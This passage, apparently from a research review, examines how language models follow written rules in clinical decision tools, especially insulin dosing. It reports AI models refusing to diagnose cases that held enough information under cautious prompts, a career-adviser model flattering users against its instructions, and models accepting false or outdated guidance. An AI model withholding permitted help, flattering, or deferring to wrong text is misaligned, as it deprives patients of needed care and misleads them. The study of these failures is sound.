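On MEGA-CDP, code did much better than either model alone. Four more elaborate methods, some of which used about twenty model calls per case, scored at most 83.7 with Qwen3-8B. Retrieval lowered the scores, perhaps because the retrieved passages sometimes left out the condition that decided the case.

The gap nearly vanished on MedGUIDE because the guideline often leaves several answer options open, and the model still has to choose among them after the code has run. Executing a rule perfectly helps only to the extent that the rule determines the answer, and a general caution about high doses hardly determines it.

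The large gap on MEGA-CDP may also overstate the code's advantage. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced the test in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-5.2 to turn guidelines into decision trees and then to write a patient case for each path through a tree. Lu and colleagues built their code from the same trees. Each case therefore contains the facts the code checks, and those facts lead to a single conclusion, which is seldom true of real records.

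Larger and newer models also make many errors on this test. Chen and colleagues gave each model the full guideline and counted correct final decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 75.4% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.1% and GPT-5.4 63.1%. Qwen3-8B got 60.9% on this measure but 83.2 on Lu and colleagues' agreement score, so the two measures can't be compared directly. When the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in 45.4% of cases.

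### Errors in the rule and errors in the facts

A wrong decision can come from misapplying the rule or misreading the patient's record. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues gave a model and their code identical patient facts from real lung cancer records. Each had to place the patient in one of nine treatment scenarios. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the scenario implied by the treating clinician's plan. Each row for the model adds to the prompt in the row above.

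| Who chose, and with what | All patients | Cancer has not spread | Cancer has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, list of scenarios only | 38.3 | 69.4 | 4.9 |
| Model, plus the written entry rules | 59.5 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| Model, plus step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Model, plus nine worked examples | 35.4 | 58.2 | 11.0 |
| Code | 79.9 | 73.5 | 86.8 |

The written rules raised agreement by 21 points, and all of the gain came from patients whose cancer had spread. Applying the rules to those patients means checking, in order, whether the tumour has a certain kind of mutation, whether it has progressed after earlier treatment, and how many sites it has reached. For the other patients, the model did almost as well as the code without the rules, and adding them changed nothing. This fits the idea that a rule helps only where the model's default is wrong. Even with the rules in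 the prompt, the model trailed the code by 38 points on patients whose cancer had spread.

The code follows the rules exactly, yet it matched the doctors in only 79.9% of cases. Either some doctors departed from the guideline, some extracted facts were wrong, or the program that read the scenario from the doctor's plan made mistakes. Comparing the model's choices with the code's would have measured more cleanly how well the model applied the rules.

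Another test ran the same code on two kinds of input. The code matched the clinicians' scenario in 67.0% of cases when given a structured list of facts and a separately determined cancer stage, but in 24.7% when given a free-text description and a stage guessed by the model. It applied the rules perfectly both times, so the drop came entirely from worse information.

These small models had difficulty reading the record. Qwen2.5-7B got every part of the cancer stage right in 8.1% of English-language cases when it worked out the stage by itself, and in only 26.9% when it extracted the evidence and code calculated the stage.

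Applying a threshold is easier in insulin control because the model receives glucose as a number and can compare the latest reading with the threshold with almost no interpretation. Insulin on board, like the cancer stage, has to be worked out from other information, which is a good reason to supply the calculated value, as Sarkar's controller and DiabAgent do.

### Many rules at once

Most tests of what makes models less likely to comply use rules about text, such as word counts and forbidden words. They show how reliably a model follows instructions in general, but nobody has repeated them with insulin doses.

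In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay and checked each rule with code. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, none of its essays followed them all. The other four models also fell to zero or nearly zero by 80 rules, whether the rules were in a list, a table or ordinary prose.

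The limit can be much lower when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules, some of which required the model to keep count or track a structure as it wrote. GPT-5.5, the best of them, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer.

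Vasileva found that breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another. Because the failures are nearly independent, a model that follows each of seven rules 90% of the time follows all seven only about 48% of the time. Models could handle only one or two more rules when they were allowed to correct their answers or were scored on the best of five attempts. As the number of rules grew, compliance fell much less for rules that called for a single yes-or-no choice than for rules that required tracking.

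Luo and Zhu's expert-rule prompt has far fewer rules than Eliav's longer lists, and the model answers with one number instead of an essay, so the number of rules alone is unlikely to explain the mistakes in Luo and Zhu's case studies. The kind of rule is a more useful distinction. Stopping insulin when glucose is below 70 is a yes-or-no choice, but accounting for insulin on board, which both models neglected, requires tracking earlier doses.

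The position of a rule can also matter. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude and Gemini models more often followed constraints that came late in the prompt, unlike Llama and Qwen3 models. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), an overview of such tests, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. In an insulin controller's prompt, the rules come before the readings, so a developer could easily try repeating the most important rule at the end.

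### Long runs

The running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues is the closest to insulin control because the model has to keep a number up to date. The prompt lists words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Adding up the sixteen past rates in Luo and Zhu's prompt takes about as many steps, and is harder because each dose also fades with time.

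Sinha and colleagues also tested whether earlier mistakes lead to later ones. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, and the next answer became less accurate as that share increased. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. GPT-5, with reasoning, could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, so current reasoning models should be able to add up sixteen past doses if they attempt it.

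Each step in Luo and Zhu's experiment was a new request, so the models did not have a growing conversation, but each request included the model's own past insulin rates. If those rates had been too high, a model might have treated high rates as normal for the patient, which would be a similar effect. Luo and Zhu did not test this.

Zhu and Yuan tested six models in conversations of up to 50 turns, which is relevant to controllers that keep one long conversation. At turn 50, the models could restate a numerical rule every time but followed it only 79.2% of the time. That is 5 failures in 24 attempts, all of which involved counting something in the reply, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably models compare a glucose reading with a limit.

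Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 had to avoid bullet points and include an incident number in every reply. It avoided bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the number. Gemma 4 31B never used bullet points at any point in the conversation, so the problem depends on the model. It might be safer to write "answer 0 when glucose is below 70" than "do not give insulin below 70", because the first requires the same dose but tells the model what to output.

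### Rules in the system prompt and requests from the user

A system prompt is supposed to take priority over what a user writes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of incompatible formatting instructions, such as to answer in a data format or in plain prose. All eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when nothing contradicted them. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 10% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were both less likely to follow an instruction in the system prompt than the same instruction placed first in the user's message.

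These models belong to the same families as those in the insulin experiment, but that experiment had no such conflict because the user message contained glucose readings and a request for a rate. The finding would matter if patients could write to the controller. A patient with a reading of 65 might ask for a large dose because they are about to eat, and a model like Llama-3.1-8B might give it.

Newer models generally resist such requests better, though not reliably. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt in 84.6% of direct conflicts on average. Most of the rules concern text, but some limit which software tools a model may use or what values it may pass to them, which is closer to limiting a dose. Models complied least with the rules on which tools they could call.

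When instructions don't conflict, the best place for a rule depends on the model. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5.

### Vague wording

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) compared the replies of a deployed GPT-4o career adviser with its instructions. The adviser followed the rules that are easy to check, such as a cap on reply length.

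Instructions about manner had less effect. The adviser was told to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it almost never challenged them and praised them in half of its turns. Nobody noticed until the team had coded all 17,930 conversation turns, because a missing challenge is easy to overlook.

The instruction "be cautious with high doses" is hard to check, more like "challenge people gently" than a cap on length. A developer reading the dosing log can't tell whether 4 U/h was a cautious choice or what the model would have given anyway. The developer could check a rule such as "never give more than 1 unit in any hour" against every line of the log. For the nine-year-old in Luo and Zhu's case study, that rule would have prohibited the second of the four doses in the stacking example.

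## What happens when the written rule contradicts the model's medical knowledge?

Most dosing rules repeat what a model already learned in training, so when a model stops insulin at 65 mg/dL, nobody can tell whether it followed the prompt or would have stopped anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give the model a rule that contradicts its training and see which one the dose matches.

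Suppose the model would choose dose k without the rule, the rule calls for dose r, and the model actually gives dose d. The weight of the rule is then

w = (d − k) ÷ (r − k)

A w of 1 means the model followed the rule fully, 0 means the rule had no effect, and anything in between means the decision blended the rule with what the model would have done without it. A high weight is good when a correct rule replaces a wrong habit, such as ignoring insulin on board, but bad when a wrong or outdated rule replaces sound knowledge.

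### One drug and five supplied doses

One example from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) shows several of these outcomes. The researchers asked models 249 questions about drug doses, each with a page from a medical reference website, and multiplied the dose on the page by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the page gives as 30 mg. Without the page, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg.

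| Dose in the supplied text (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 30 (correct) | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 20 |

The model corrected its mistake when given the correct text, but made a new one when the text was wrong by half. When the text was wrong by a factor of ten, the model ignored it and gave its original wrong answer again. It also rejected 12 mg and accepted 45 mg, although 12 mg is closer to 20 mg.

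The test also covered five other subjects, such as sports records and dates. When the model's own answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o gave the text's answer 61% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 31%. Both models followed the text less often the further it was from the truth. Few answers seem to have blended the two, since only 6.5% of GPT-4o's and 10% of Claude's matched neither the text nor the model's own answer.

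GPT-4 also followed the text less when Wu and colleagues told it to use reasonable judgement than when they told it to adhere strictly to the text. So a developer has some control over w, at least in these 2024 models.

### Trial evidence for poisons

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used much more extreme contradictions. They took 203 questions from expert reviews, each asking whether a treatment does better or worse than an alternative, along with the clinical trials that answer it. They kept the trial results but replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. This produced 809 altered questions, some with trials that appeared to support heroin or mustard gas.

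Nine models answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". They included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which Luo and Zhu also used for insulin. Without the trials, the models were more often uncertain about the strange treatments, but with the trials they answered much as they had for the real treatment.

Mo and colleagues also told the models to be sceptical and to question whether the claims were plausible, but replacing the real treatment still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Giving the models the role of an experienced clinician made no difference. None of the 1,600 replies checked was a refusal. With toxic substances, up to 80% of replies did not indicate that anything was wrong.

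Some replies showed a conflict. One model wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article. Another interpreted "SIM card" as possibly meaning a flat, absorbable material and continued with the task. A third simply calculated percentages for the "ladder" group.

The team trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations to distinguish everyday objects from treatments. At the first mention of "toaster" in the altered trials, the model still represented it largely as an object. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled it a treatment. This didn't happen when the word appeared in random sentences from medical trials. This case study covers only one word, but it suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge and lost it as it processed the text.

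The team tried two remedies on two small models. One remedy used another model to flag implausible evidence. The other had the model answer from memory first, then showed it that answer beside the trials. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

The models' answers are partly defensible because the questions ask what the studies show, and a reader could answer that accurately while knowing that mustard gas is a poison. Mo and colleagues don't claim that models should always reject such text. But a careful doctor would still add a warning, and the models seldom did. These results are better evidence that models fail to object than that they would give a lethal dose, because an insulin controller has to act on its text rather than summarise it.

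### Outdated guidance

Later evidence can also show that an expert rule is wrong. Doctors thought intensive glucose control helped critically ill patients until the 2009 NICE-SUGAR trial found that it increased deaths. A prompt based on the earlier advice would have contained a rule that experts supported but that harmed patients.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this reversal in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. Their test, DriftMedQA, uses 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines. They wrote a contradictory version of each, for example by changing a glucose threshold or an age limit, to stand in for outdated advice. A model turned both versions into a total of 4,290 patient scenarios, and seven models had to endorse or reject the advice.

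GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B, the larger model in the case studies of the nine-year-old, endorsed 92% of the current advice and rejected 27.8% of the outdated advice. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected the most outdated advice, at 80%.

The team then used software to add the two closest current guideline recommendations to the prompt for each scenario. The software found the right one 92% of the time. All the models that received these recommendations became better at endorsing current advice. But Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B became worse at rejecting outdated advice, even though the prompt usually contained the correction. When Llama-3-8B accepted at least one version in a pair, it accepted both contradictory versions 45% of the time without the recommendations and 70% with them.

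This may be because the two versions share nearly all their words. A model that doesn't compare the numbers could take a guideline for adults under 60 as support for a scenario about adults under 70. In DriftMedQA, combining the guideline text with preference training, which rewards a model for choosing the current version, brought Llama-3-8B's figure down to 26%. However, the team had trained the models on the same 195 recommendations until they made no errors, so this result doesn't show that they would handle a new rule.

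The outdated advice was also artificial, and much of it may never have been official guidance. The models' high acceptance rates may therefore reflect a general tendency to agree more than older medicine learned in training. That would be just as worrying for a dosing prompt, because a model with this tendency would also accept a wrong cut-off.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,709 revisions to real guidelines, including 116 changed thresholds and 152 changed doses or schedules. They gave the models the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked for current advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but applied only 77.9% in full. Qwen3-4B recognised 90.8% and applied 58.5% in full.

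So even when a rule is correct, the model often applies only part of it. Qwen3-4B more often left out something, such as a condition on which patients the new advice covers, than mixed old and new advice, which it did in 4.5% of its replies. Telling it to give the new evidence priority cut the mixtures to 2.7% but barely changed how often it applied the revision fully (59.3%). Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the replies and found that 144 had applied the revision incompletely, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. In an insulin prompt, a similar failure would be to apply "stop below 90 unless glucose is rising fast" without the exception.

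Models in general may have trouble with exceptions. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) reports that 28 models were right 57.7% of the time when a drug warning should apply, but only 37.1% when it should be withdrawn. If this carries over to dosing, developers may find it easier to tighten a model's limits than to relax them.

### Errors that look official

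A rule in a system prompt usually reads like a guideline, and that style is persuasive. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical questions with one false sentence added in support of a wrong answer. The addition reduced average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%.

The models abandoned 69.5% of the answers they had originally got right when the false sentence looked like a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure, compared with 18.5% when it looked like the patient's own belief. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a similar result for 20 models, which accepted mistakes in realistic discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media posts.

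False thresholds overturned 60.9% of correct answers in MedMisBench. A wrong insulin cut-off in a system prompt would combine two of the more persuasive features, an official tone and a number. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little, but it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of overturned answers from 61.7% to 65.0%. A warning that the added text might be false reduced the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 points in the three models Zhou and colleagues tested it on.

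The models did much better when the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right answer, abandoning only 18.7% of their correct answers even when there was a false one supporting each wrong option. Most dosing prompts state each rule once and include nothing that would contradict it if it were wrong.

### Moving the insulin cut-off

None of the insulin studies described so far varied a written cut-off, so this example is hypothetical. With no written cut-off, a model stops insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL. A developer adds the rule "give no insulin when glucose is below 70", then changes the number to 90 and later to 150.

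The first two cut-offs are realistic, since Luo and Zhu's prompt uses 70 and Lops and colleagues' code uses 90. A cut-off of 150 is implausible because it lies above the prompt's target range of 70 to 140, so a patient inside that range would get no insulin, not even the background supply.

The table shows the glucose level below which the model would stop insulin under each version of the rule.

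| Behaviour | Rule says 70 | Rule says 90 | Rule says 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the written number | 70 | 90 | 150 |
| Obeys, but keeps its own limit if stricter | 80 | 90 | 150 |
| Relies on prior knowledge | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Compromises halfway (w = 0.5) | 75 | 85 | 115 |
| Adopts only plausible numbers | 70 | 90 | 80 |

Developers who add the rule in the first row as a safeguard could make the model less cautious. The rule forbids insulin below 70 but doesn't require it above 70, so a model that already withholds insulin below 80 can keep doing so and still comply. If the model instead lowers its own limit to 70, it will give insulin at 75, where it previously gave none.

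With the cut-off at 90, the patterns differ noticeably only at readings between 80 and 90. The cut-off of 150 separates them most clearly. At a reading of 130, a model that follows the rule gives no dose, while one that relies on its own knowledge gives its usual dose.

The model could also compromise by giving smaller doses. If its usual rate at 130 is 0.6 U/h, it might give 0.3. But the average would also be 0.3 if it gave 0.6 in half the runs and nothing in the other half, which is inconsistency rather than compromise. The developer has to look at the individual doses to tell which happened.

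Time in range might not show the problem at all, because a patient whose glucose stays between 150 and 180 is always within the commonly used range.

A real model may well follow a cut-off of 150, which is less than twice its own limit of 80. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg, more than twice its own answer of 20 mg, and MedMisBench found that false thresholds usually prevail. The olanzapine example suggests the pattern in the last row instead, since GPT-4o ignored a dose there, but that dose was ten times too high. The prediction is still a guess, because the evidence comes from questions about facts, not from dosing decisions.

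### Should the model judge the rule?

A model that follows any written rule will also follow rules that contain errors. Suppose a developer copies "stop insulin below 5" from a guideline that measures glucose in mmol/L, where 5 equals about 90 mg/dL. The controller's readings are in mg/dL, so they never fall below 5, and a model that follows the rule literally never stops insulin. A model that used its medical knowledge would probably recognise the mistake. To correct it, the model would have to reinterpret the text, which is also how a SIM card came to be treated as an absorbable material.

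A model that judges its rules can't be relied on to follow them. A model that rejects a cut-off of 150 could also reject a correct cut-off of 90 because it usually uses 80. A rule that looks wrong may also be deliberate, for instance if a clinician has raised the cut-off for a patient who can't feel low glucose coming on. And the model may mainly catch obvious errors. GPT-4o rejected 300 mg of olanzapine, which a proofreader would probably catch, but accepted 45 mg, which a proofreader could easily miss.

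It therefore matters a great deal how often the rules are right. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no health questions with no document, a correct one or an incorrect one. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of documents that must be correct before supplying them gives higher accuracy than supplying none.

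| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 71% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | None |

Qwen2.5-7B did worse even with correct documents, perhaps because the documents average over 2,000 words. A one-line dosing rule would be easier to use. The prompt also instructed the models to answer from the document, so GPT-4o was often violating that instruction when it answered correctly despite an incorrect document.

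Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this trade-off. If a share q of the supplied texts is correct, the expected score of any fixed policy is

S(q) = q × S(all correct) + (1 − q) × S(all wrong)

This is a straight line, and a system with access to q can choose the policy whose line is highest at that point. Always trusting the text, or always trusting the model, can therefore never beat such a system, and does worse at any q where another policy's line is higher. Pham and Tran tested thirteen methods on general-knowledge questions, and none did well both when the text was correct and when it was wrong. They also show that the size of a disagreement alone is not enough to tell which source is wrong.

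Clinicians' dosing rules are presumably right far more often than 71% of the time, which favours having the model obey them. But a wrong rule in a system prompt applies to every patient at every decision, whereas a wrong document spoils only one answer. A developer who wants an obedient model therefore has good reason to check the rules thoroughly before using them.

Language models may not be much help with that check. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, looked for contradictions among 12 guidelines on one class of diabetes drugs. Working alone, GPT-5 and the other models tested found at most 18% of the conflicts. A system that translated the recommendations into logic and ran a solver had an F1 score of 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5. F1 accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, and its maximum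 is 1. The comparison somewhat favours the solver system, because Xie and Du built the test from that system's output, which experts then corrected.

Of the conflicts they found, 90.6% appear only in patients who meet the conditions of two recommendations at once, so reading each recommendation separately would not reveal them. Similarly, the insulin rules "Give no insulin below 90" and "give more insulin when an unreported meal is raising glucose" both sound sensible, but they contradict each other when a patient's glucose is below 90 and rising from an unreported meal.

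## When does a written caution make care worse?

A correct caution can still do harm. Giving less insulin leads to fewer episodes of low glucose but more of high glucose, so a rule that makes a model hold back replaces some errors with others. Whether care improves depends on how often the model was overdosing before and whether it now withholds doses that patients need.

### When holding back pays

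Let p be the probability that a dose would cause a low, L the harm of that low, and C the harm of withholding a dose the patient needed. Withholding does less expected harm when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C ÷ (L + C)

Suppose a low is nine times as harmful as missing a needed dose. The model should then withhold any dose with more than a 10% risk of causing a low. If a warning about high doses makes it also withhold doses with a 5% risk, then withholding 100 of these doses prevents 5 lows, which are as harmful as 45 missed doses, but makes patients miss 95 doses they needed.

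A general caution mainly lowers the level of risk at which the model withholds a dose. An instruction to subtract insulin on board gives the model a better estimate of that risk, so it can prevent lows without withholding as many needed doses.

Language models seem to differ in how readily they act as well as in how well they judge. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency in similar ways but set different thresholds for each category. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more overall. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice to patients, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases when prompted, the lowest rate of any model, but its rate of unnecessary care was 56.9%. Gemini Pro missed 63.7% of the cases that needed a professional, but its rate of unnecessary care was 14.6%.

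### What too little insulin does

Pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in reserve, so if the pump stops delivering, they soon have almost no insulin. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* puts the longest safe disconnection at one hour, after which ketosis, the first stage of ketoacidosis, may develop. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* warns that glucose can rise sharply and ketones can appear within four to six hours. At a Norwegian hospital described in *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis*, forgotten or omitted insulin was the presumed cause of 91 of 276 ketoacidosis admissions among people with known type 1 diabetes, and pump failure caused another 24.

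The slower harm is to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The main evidence comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomised 1,441 people to intensive or conventional insulin treatment and followed them for an average of 6.5 years, according to the review *Metabolic memory*. *Molecular mechanism and intervention measures of microvascular complications in diabetes* reports that intensive treatment cut the risk of retinal disease by 76% among participants whose retinas were healthy at the start. But aiming lower is not always better, since *Beyond blood glucose targets* found that severe low blood sugar was more frequent with tighter targets in French intensive-care units.

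People can be too cautious as well. Mesa Díaz, Belmonte Lomas and colleagues (2025), in *Fear of hypoglycemia is linked to poorer glycemic control*, studied 173 adults with type 1 diabetes in Seville. Those with a strong fear of lows spent 59.1% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 65.0% for the others. They also spent more time at 250 mg/dL or above (12.4% against 8.6%). They had 10.3 lows in two weeks and the others had 11.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Caution may have raised the fearful group's glucose without preventing many lows. But the study measured everyone only once, so harder-to-control diabetes may also have caused the fear.

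### A prompt that asks whether the evidence is enough

The most detailed test of a written caution in current models concerns clinical answers, not insulin. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave each of four models 300 versions of clinical questions. Many versions lacked important information, such as test results or patient details. Each model answered every version with both a standard prompt and an evidence prompt.

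The standard prompt instructed the model to answer "as accurately and safely as possible". The evidence prompt instructed it to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether that evidence was sufficient, and then answer, avoiding a definitive diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. Another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored the answers for "unsafe overconfidence", roughly defined as giving firm advice on insufficient or contradictory information without admitting uncertainty or asking for more information.

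| Percentage of answers | Standard prompt | Evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe overconfidence | 49.3 | 24.7 |
| Potentially harmful treatment advice | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Asked for missing information | 10.6 | 63.8 |
| Next step in line with guidelines | 43.2 | 74.4 |
| Correct diagnosis, complete cases only | 80.3 | 50.3 |
| No diagnosis given, complete cases only | 12.7 | 46.4 |

The first four rows show a large improvement. In the last two, which come from a separate set of 330 pairs of answers, the models had all the information they needed but often refused to use it.

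### The headings or the instruction?

The evidence prompt added both four headings and an instruction to withhold firm advice, so the scoring model might have given higher scores because of the headings alone. Afrasyab therefore ran two more prompts with the same headings but different instructions, on a smaller set of 480 answers per prompt.

| Headings | Instruction | Unsafe overconfidence (%) |
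|---|---|---|
| None | Standard prompt | 46.7 |
| Four | State whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7 |
| Four | Withhold firm advice if it is insufficient | 22.9 |
| Four | Commit to a definitive answer | 79.8 |

The rate ranged from 23% to 80% with identical headings, so the headings can't explain the result. The instruction to commit also raised the rate of potentially harmful treatment advice to 31.0%, from 10.0% with the neutral instruction.

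Afrasyab divides the full effect, 46.7 − 22.9 = 23.8 points, into 9.0 points for the structure (46.7 − 37.7) and 14.8 for the instruction to withhold (37.7 − 22.9). These parts must add up to the full effect because 37.7 cancels out, so the sum doesn't show that structure and instruction work independently. Testing that would require a prompt with the instruction but no structure.

Afrasyab partly tested this by trying two rewordings of the evidence prompt, one of them in plain prose without headings, on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The rewordings reduced unsafe overconfidence by 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 for the original prompt on the same cases. The headings seem unnecessary, but asking the model to weigh the evidence before it answers may still matter.

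### Two judges and two sizes of effect

When a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers with the same rubric, the improvement shrank from 24.7 to 13.1 points. Of the 3,534 answers both judges scored, the first rated 1,147 unsafe that the second rated safe, and the reverse happened for 15.

Doctors who didn't know which prompt had produced an answer sided with the second judge. Two doctors agreed that all 46 disputed answers they could assess were safe. Afrasyab excluded a third doctor's ratings from this set because they looked automatically generated. In another set, which all three rated, the first judge flagged all six answers that most of the doctors considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

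That false-alarm rate can't have applied equally to both prompts. If it had, the first judge would have flagged at least 45% of answers under each, but it flagged only 24.7% under the evidence prompt. Either the doctors' sample was unusual or the judge raised fewer false alarms when an answer listed missing evidence. In the second case, part of the measured gain comes from the judge wrongly flagging fewer safe answers.

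The judge also flagged 64.0% of answers to complete cases as unsafely overconfident under the standard prompt, although that label is supposed to apply only when information is insufficient or contradictory. The direction of the effect is well supported, since both judges found it and the control prompts produced such different rates. Its size is uncertain, and so is the fall in harmful treatment advice, which the first judge also scored.

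### How many right answers did caution cost?

Under the standard prompt, the models gave a correct diagnosis in 80.3% of the complete cases and no diagnosis in 12.7%. If all the remaining answers were wrong diagnoses, the error rate was 7.0%, compared with 3.3% under the evidence prompt. On that assumption, the caution removed about 3.7 wrong diagnoses and 30 correct ones per 100 cases, or about eight correct diagnoses for each wrong one.

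When the models gave a diagnosis, it was right about 92% of the time under the standard prompt and 94% under the evidence prompt. The evidence prompt made them withhold diagnoses much more often, but they were barely better at choosing which ones to withhold. Withheld diagnoses also jumped on complete cases, which contradicts Afrasyab's suggestion that the evidence prompt acts mainly on incomplete ones. Afrasyab based that suggestion on the rate of unsafe overconfidence, which barely fell on complete cases.

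The cost varied enormously by model.

| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, standard → evidence prompt (%) | Change in correct diagnoses, complete cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3 → 27.0 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3 → 15.3 | −7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 → 5.7 | −10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7 → 50.7 | −58 |

The four losses average 19 points when weighted equally, but the pooled loss is 30. Gemini must have supplied between about 42% and 50% of the cases for the pooled loss to be that high, so it reflects Gemini's results more than those of the other three. A third language model scored the diagnoses, and no doctor checked its work.

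Grok was seldom overconfident under the standard prompt, so a caution had little room to help, and its accuracy still fell by 10 points. A caution also had little room to help the models that controlled simulated pumps in DiabAgent, because there were few episodes of low blood sugar left to prevent.

### A condition the model has to judge

The evidence prompt told models to withhold firm advice only if the evidence was insufficient, but they applied that condition too widely. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar condition on 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists had judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis. Its prompt told models to diagnose only if the note contained enough information, and otherwise to abstain.

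The table shows how often four of the models declined to diagnose. The last column is the difference between the other two. It would be 100 for a model that applied the condition perfectly and zero for one that declined equally often regardless of how much information it had.

| Model | Declined, information insufficient (%) | Declined, information sufficient (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 76.0 | 58.3 | 17.7 |
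| GPT-5.4 | 29.9 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Mistral and GPT-5.4 were almost equally bad at telling sufficient notes from insufficient ones. Mistral looks far safer in the first column because it declined more often. Even with the largest reasoning budget tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to diagnose in about 71% of the cases with sufficient notes.

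The instruction helped somewhat when the models received each note in stages. Without it, they made most diagnoses before the psychiatrists considered the information sufficient, and these were less accurate than diagnoses made at the right time. With it, the models made more diagnoses at the right time, but in many cases they never made one. Only 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the first column is based on fewer than about a hundred cases per model.

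Luo and Zhu's expert-rule prompt includes advice to give a lower or zero dose when uncertain. This is the same kind of condition, and a model could apply it just as widely.

### Zero is also a dose

In Afrasyab's study, the models avoided overconfidence mostly by asking for specific missing data or explicitly declining to diagnose. An insulin controller that can reply only with a number can do neither. Its number sets the patient's insulin rate for the next 15 minutes, so even a zero has physical effects, unlike a reply of "I can't tell."

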